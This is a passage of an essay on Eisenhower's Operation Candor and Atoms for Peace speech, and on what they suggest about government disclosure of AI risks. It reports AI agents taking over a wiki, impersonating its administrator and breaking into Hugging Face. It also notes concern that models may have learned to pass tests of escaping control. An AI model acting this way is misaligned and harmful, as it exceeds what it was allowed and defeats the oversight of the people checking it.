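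Eisenhower also left out the July draft's Soviet numbers and any date by which the Soviet Union might have enough bombs. He said that atomic weapons had "virtually achieved conventional status" in the American armed services, but he didn't explain what this meant for how the country would fight. This was a vague version of a new security policy, NSC 162/2, which he had approved less than six weeks earlier. *Memorandum by the Under Secretary of State (Smith) to the President* (1953) quoted the policy's instruction to consider nuclear weapons "as available for use as other munitions" in a war, and reported that the State and Defense Departments disagreed about what the instruction meant.

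The speech ended with the proposal for the pool. Governments would contribute uranium and fissionable material to an international atomic energy agency, as far as "elementary prudence" allowed. The agency would guard the material and find ways to use it in agriculture, medicine and especially the generation of electricity for regions that lacked power. Countries could begin with small contributions and would not first have to agree on a worldwide system of inspection. Eisenhower hoped that the agency would also start to reduce the explosive power of the world's stockpiles, but small contributions could reduce it only if countries stopped replacing the material they gave away.

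### After the speech

American newspapers almost unanimously praised the speech, but they gave far more space to the hope of peace than to the warnings about the growing danger, so the hopeful ending weakened the part that came from the panel. The Soviet government objected that reactors for electricity would increase the supply of material for bombs. The objection was serious because ordinary reactors produce plutonium. American officials answered that safeguards could stop countries from diverting it, but Touran notes that an American task force later conceded that any large and determined country could build a nuclear arsenal. After years of negotiation, the International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957.

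The pool did not slow the arms race. The American stockpile grew from 1,169 weapons in 1953 to about 22,000 in 1961, when historians estimate that the Soviet Union had about 2,500. In 1953 Oppenheimer had compared America's twenty-thousandth bomb with the Soviet two-thousandth, and the 1961 stockpiles were close to those numbers.

In November 1953, William Borden, a former congressional staff director, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. On 3 December, five days before the Atoms for Peace speech, Eisenhower ordered officials to cut Oppenheimer off from secret information. Strauss told him on 21 December that the AEC had suspended his clearance, and after a hearing in 1954 the commission voted not to restore it. The formal charges concerned his Communist associations and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb, so the case does not show that the government punished him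 for advocating candor. But it removed the best-informed advocate of candor from government, and other advisers could see what had happened to him.

In *Dark Sun*, Rhodes tells this part of Oppenheimer's life mainly through the hydrogen bomb and the security case, with Strauss as his great opponent. The council's papers also show that Eisenhower adopted some of Oppenheimer's advice in the months before he cut Oppenheimer off, and that resistance to candor extended well beyond Strauss. Humphrey objected for practical reasons unrelated to Oppenheimer, and Eisenhower kept rejecting drafts.

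On 1 March 1954, the United States tested Bravo, a 15-megaton hydrogen bomb, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its fallout contaminated nearby atolls and a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. Strauss told reporters on 31 March that a hydrogen bomb could destroy any city, even New York, and the remark made headlines.

The AEC was less open about fallout. Touran describes a diagram showing the fallout if Bravo had exploded in Washington. Fully exposed people in Philadelphia would have received a lifetime dose of more than 1,000 roentgens, and those in New York more than 500, enough to kill about half of them. The AEC classified the diagram as secret, and few people outside the commission saw it. The State and Defense Departments then delayed the AEC's public report on fallout until February 1955. While officials were deciding what to say, Eisenhower wanted advice from the country's best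 advertising man. The officials consulted the head of Coca-Cola, who recommended not talking to Americans about fallout at all.

### Openness or persuasion

Historians disagree about what Eisenhower was trying to do. The Eisenhower Library says he felt a moral duty to warn Americans and the world. Hewlett and Holl, as Touran summarises them, also think he was very serious about candor. In a 1989 article on the proposal to postpone the Mike test, Barton Bernstein traced Operation Candor to the panel's report and to Eisenhower's liking for its advice.

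Others see a propaganda campaign. Martin Medhurst, a scholar of political rhetoric, argued in 1987 that Eisenhower's advisers designed the speech to win a psychological victory over the Soviet Union. Chernus, in *Apocalypse Management*, goes further and argues, against most historians, that Eisenhower never sought a genuine reconciliation with the Soviet government. The private remarks of Lambie, Adams and Cutler support the propaganda reading, at least as an account of what the president's staff wanted.

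Eisenhower's motives are harder to judge, because he would often have said the same things whether he wanted to inform the public or persuade it. His warning that no amount of spending could guarantee safety was true and unwelcome, but it also suited his wish to limit the military budget. Fallout is a better test, because telling people about it was likely to increase opposition to nuclear testing, and officials delayed doing so for almost a year. Eisenhower may have believed in an informed public, but his government was candid mainly when that helped its policies.

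## What the episode supports in arguments about AI

No writer on AI appears to have cited the panel or Operation Candor, so the argument below is a reconstruction. Posts that apply *Dark Sun* to AI, on forums like LessWrong and the EA Forum, mostly discuss Soviet espionage, plans for international control and the decision to build the hydrogen bomb. Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons about AI from nuclear history, but mentions neither the panel nor Candor. One of those works, Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), discusses secrecy but covers only 1944 to 1951, ending just before Acheson appointed the panel.

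Eisenhower's speech has had more attention. Hatz describes a proposal called "Chips for Peace", in which countries would regulate advanced AI at home, share its benefits and restrict the supply of computer chips to countries that stayed out. *Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace Speech*, a post on LessWrong, reprints the whole address and invites readers to imagine a similar one about AI. These writers focus mainly on international cooperation, and so on the offer at the end of the speech, while the argument for candor depends more on the warnings before it.

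Eisenhower took up Oppenheimer's advice on candor but followed it only in part. On candor, it is therefore too simple to say that the United States ignored Oppenheimer, as a member of Congress did in the Scientific American article *Oppenheimer Offers Us a Fresh Warning of AI's Danger*, which argued that the country should not repeat the mistake with AI.

Applied to AI, the panel's reasoning would go roughly like this:

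1. Insiders know that the technology is gravely dangerous.
2. The public does not know this.
3. Secrecy makes policy worse.
4. The government should therefore tell the public the main facts.

The conclusion also assumes that the government has the facts, and that publishing them would do more good than harm.

### What insiders know

The panel had secret figures, and the Mike test had shown what a thermonuclear explosion could do. People who build AI have given warnings that are just as grave. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, as Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause* recounts. Several Anthropic employees later said online that the kind of AI they were building could kill billions of people within a few years.

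Other experts think these insiders are wrong. The computer scientist Cal Newport replied to the employees in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can create superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people. The evidence cannot yet settle the matter. The AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) wrote in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies test for this, but she noted that training may simply have taught the models to do well on the tests.

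Insiders know what their unreleased models can do, how much AI is speeding up their own research, and how their AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) have behaved. Other people lack this evidence and need it to judge the danger. This is a weaker claim than the panel could make about the bomb, but it still gives the government something to disclose.

### What the public knows

The size of the stockpile was secret in 1953, but Americans today hear a lot about the dangers of AI, often from the companies that build it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in January 2026 that AI companies could use their products to brainwash their users, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

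Most people's fears are less extreme. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025 and found that 64 percent feared AI would cause job losses, the most common fear in every state. The next most common, at 56 percent, was that people would come to depend on AI for their thinking.

These answers do not show how much people know about the graver warnings, which are public. But outsiders cannot see some of the evidence that insiders have, such as what unreleased models can do. The government could help by publishing that evidence, but the warnings themselves are forecasts, which it can't declassify.

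The public also learns about some AI abilities and incidents late. Daniel Kokotajlo (2025), who used to work at OpenAI, made an informed guess in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* that an important new ability typically exists for three to nine months before a company announces it. In 2026, OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board, and in May they began impersonating one of its administrators. The public didn't hear about it until September, though Moody (2026) wrote in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* that OpenAI seemed to have known for many months.

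Anthropic's August 2026 report on the risks of its models is a subtler case. In the public version, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public wording was defensible, and more informative than the "substantial progress" that Oppenheimer complained about. But it gave readers a less accurate picture of the company's own view than it could have.

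### How secrecy affects decisions

Secrecy kept even Kennan, who advised on the hydrogen bomb, from knowing how many bombs the country had. Kokotajlo expects a similar problem with AGI, which he defines as AI at least as good as the best people at every cognitive task. He predicts that the company that builds it first will keep it secret while using it to develop still more powerful systems, because its leaders will fear a backlash and competition. He expects them to tell the White House, though, so that the president sees any whistleblower as a traitor. A few dozen people would then have to work out whether the AI is trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their concerns to take seriously.

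Kokotajlo thinks such a group would probably trust an AI it shouldn't. He would have companies publish their arguments that their systems are safe and let outside scientists study the models, which he guesses would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the problem. He accepts that the same few people would still make the decisions, but outsiders could at least point out mistakes before it was too late.

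METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how secrecy can limit outside review. Most of the METR staff who worked on it judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR could publish that conclusion, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers.

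METR was free to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is better than the AEC's "no comment" because readers know what kind of evidence is missing. But METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own staff nor Anthropic's researchers were sure how to put it together. Other specialists might have interpreted it differently. Cotra similarly thinks nobody can develop safety standards while everyone has to rely on judgments they cannot check.

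The US government is also keeping some of its own work secret. Under a recent executive order, a small group of national security officials will build classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. Officials will use the tests to identify "covered frontier models", but the order does not publicly define the term, and the threshold is classified. The government has good reasons to hide the tests, since they might describe attacks and developers could train models to pass them. Hiding the threshold is harder to justify. Developers might aim just below a public threshold, but a secret one prevents voters and most of Congress from knowing what the government considers dangerous.

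None of this shows that secrecy has already caused a bad decision about AI. Policymakers' ignorance also has other causes. At a February 2026 meeting described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), participants said that policymakers often understand current models too poorly to write precise rules. Several speakers blamed a lack of shared language between policymakers and developers, which publishing more data would not fix.

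There is better evidence that disclosure helps. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI acknowledged the break-in at the end of the month, and in August METR showed that it was much worse than the first announcements had implied (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*). On 30 September a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on attacks by AI agents, where METR's president, Chris Painter, testified that policymakers needed reliable facts about what AI systems had done (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). The senators could hardly have examined the incident if it had stayed secret.

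### Where AI differs from the bomb

In 1953 the government owned both the weapons and the secrets. According to johnw, the July draft of Eisenhower's speech called it his duty as president and commander-in-chief to tell the country about the danger. A president today could not do the same for AI without help, because frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable models, have most of the information. So the fourth step of the argument has to change. The government would first have to make the companies report what they know and then publish the main facts itself.

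The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has suggested something similar. On 30 November 2026 he warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction and called on countries to agree that people must always keep control of it. He wants an international "Manchester Compact" that would cover, among other things, the disclosure of risks and incidents. Such an agreement could do more than a speech, but only if it required companies to disclose what they would rather keep private.

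AI also has no equivalent of the stockpile count, which would have let Eisenhower's listeners work out roughly how many cities the bombs could destroy. METR's finding of "about twice as fast" is probably the nearest thing, but it describes certain tasks at one company, and nobody knows how to calculate the chance of a catastrophe from it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

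The panel's point about enoughness applies only partly to AI. If people lost control of an AI system, it would endanger even the country that built it, so being ahead would not protect that country. In that case the panel's warning would apply to AI even more strongly than to bombs. But if people can keep control, a lead in AI might give a country a lasting advantage, and the panel's argument about bombs does not show otherwise.

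Some critics reject the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons altogether. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, is a general-purpose technology. Hatz replies that nuclear history can still provide concepts and warnings when the technologies differ. The objection is a strong one against copying nuclear treaties and inspections. It matters less for candor, where the important differences are who has the facts and how certain those facts are.

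### Objections to disclosure

Disclosure could make rivals go faster, which was Anthropic's reason for the redactions. The panel had a similar worry in 1952, when it argued that the Mike test would show Soviet scientists that a hydrogen bomb was possible. News that AI is doubling the pace of research might likewise encourage rivals to try it, even if they learned nothing about how it was done.

Kokotajlo used to oppose openness for this reason. He now thinks that rivals are already racing about as hard as they can, and that the Chinese government will find out what is happening anyway. He points out that Stalin knew more about the wartime bomb project than Congress did. This is a good argument for announcing general results, but a weaker one for publishing a method that spies have not stolen. Anthropic's redactions are easiest to defend when they cover such methods.

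Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, has since proposed a way around the problem. In July 2026 it called for delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Cotra (2026) explains in *Total research transparency would be nice* that, under the proposal, the United States and China would let each other see all their AI research and discuss banning anything that worried them. Neither could then gain much by hiding its work. But they would first need an agreement, which the American government cannot get just by being candid with Americans.

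Disclosure could also help people do harm. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, another LessWrong post, recommends that companies disclose dangerous abilities and how they manage them, without sharing everything about their models. Kokotajlo takes a similar view and would keep the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, away from terrorists. He would still give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to models that companies use only internally. That seems riskier than describing the models' abilities publicly, since a few of those researchers might misuse the models.

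Humphrey objected in 1953 that the government should not frighten people before it had a remedy. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* raises a comparable objection today, warning that apocalyptic claims could drown out more sober public debate. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer a similar worry in *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, on the website for their bestselling book about the danger of superintelligence. They argue that policy has to be based on the real situation, and that years of milder arguments have done nothing to prevent superintelligence.

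But people disagree about the real situation. The government could avoid part of the dispute by describing what AI systems have done separately from predictions. It could also point to first steps, since Cotra notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after the incidents. The events of 1953 do not show how the public would have reacted to a full account, because the administration never gave one.

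A company's warning can also promote its product, since calling the product dangerous implies that it is powerful. The researcher Nathan Matias raises this concern in *Strange Stability*, a discussion of the historian Benjamin Wilson's book of the same name. Wilson describes how the physicists Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin became famous in 1968 for criticising a weapon while they held contracts with weapons makers. Matias suggests that well-funded AI experts who warn of an apocalypse may also be seeking money and influence. He adds that he has a financial interest too, because he wants funding for independent evaluation.

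A company's interest in a claim is a reason to check the claim, but it does not make the claim false. It also helps to check whether the company discloses facts that hurt it, as the facts about fallout hurt the case for nuclear testing. Companies have to decide whether to disclose such facts when their AI agents break into someone else's computers, and OpenAI seems to have handled disclosure badly in the case of the wiki.

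### A presidential address on AI

Suppose an American president decides to give an address on AI in December 2026 and has to choose what to include. Oppenheimer thought the government should at least publish whatever the enemy must already know. The table applies that rule to some things the address might include, with rival developers and governments as the enemy.

| Possible content | Decision | Reason |
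|---|---|---|
| Roughly what the best unreleased models can do | Disclose | Rivals can probably work it out from released models or by spying |
| How much AI is speeding up research at one company | Disclose, with the uncertainty | METR has already published an estimate |
| The methods behind the speed-up | Withhold | Rivals may not know them and could copy them |
| Break-ins by AI agents, and when the company found out | Disclose | The victims and investigators already know the main facts |
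| Software flaws that the agents used | Withhold until someone fixes them | Other attackers could use them |
| A general estimate of China's progress in AI | Disclose, without the intelligence sources | The Chinese government knows its own position |
| The questions in the classified cyber tests | Withhold | Developers could train models to pass them |
| The threshold for a "covered frontier model" | Uncertain | Rivals may not know it, but the public needs it to judge the policy |
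| The chance that people lose control of AI | Disclose the range of expert opinion | Nobody has a secret answer |

The rule works fairly well for the first few items but is harder to apply to the later ones. Oppenheimer was thinking of one enemy, a government with its own bomb programme. A president speaking about AI also has to consider criminals, who know much less than the Chinese government does. Chinese researchers might already know which kinds of software flaw the newest models are good at finding, yet a public list could still help a criminal choose targets. For information like this, the president should ask what a capable criminal already knows.

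The rule does not require the president to reveal the threshold for covered models, but it sets only a minimum, and Oppenheimer also wanted people to have approximate figures from someone with authority. The president could describe the threshold in general terms, such as the ability to break into a well-defended network without human help (an invented example), and keep the exact scores secret.

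The forecast would be the hardest part to write. Eisenhower told the United Nations that he was describing the danger in American terms because those were the only "incontrovertible facts" he knew. A president today would have few such facts about where AI is heading, but could still describe what people at AI companies expect, what evidence they give, and why other experts doubt it.
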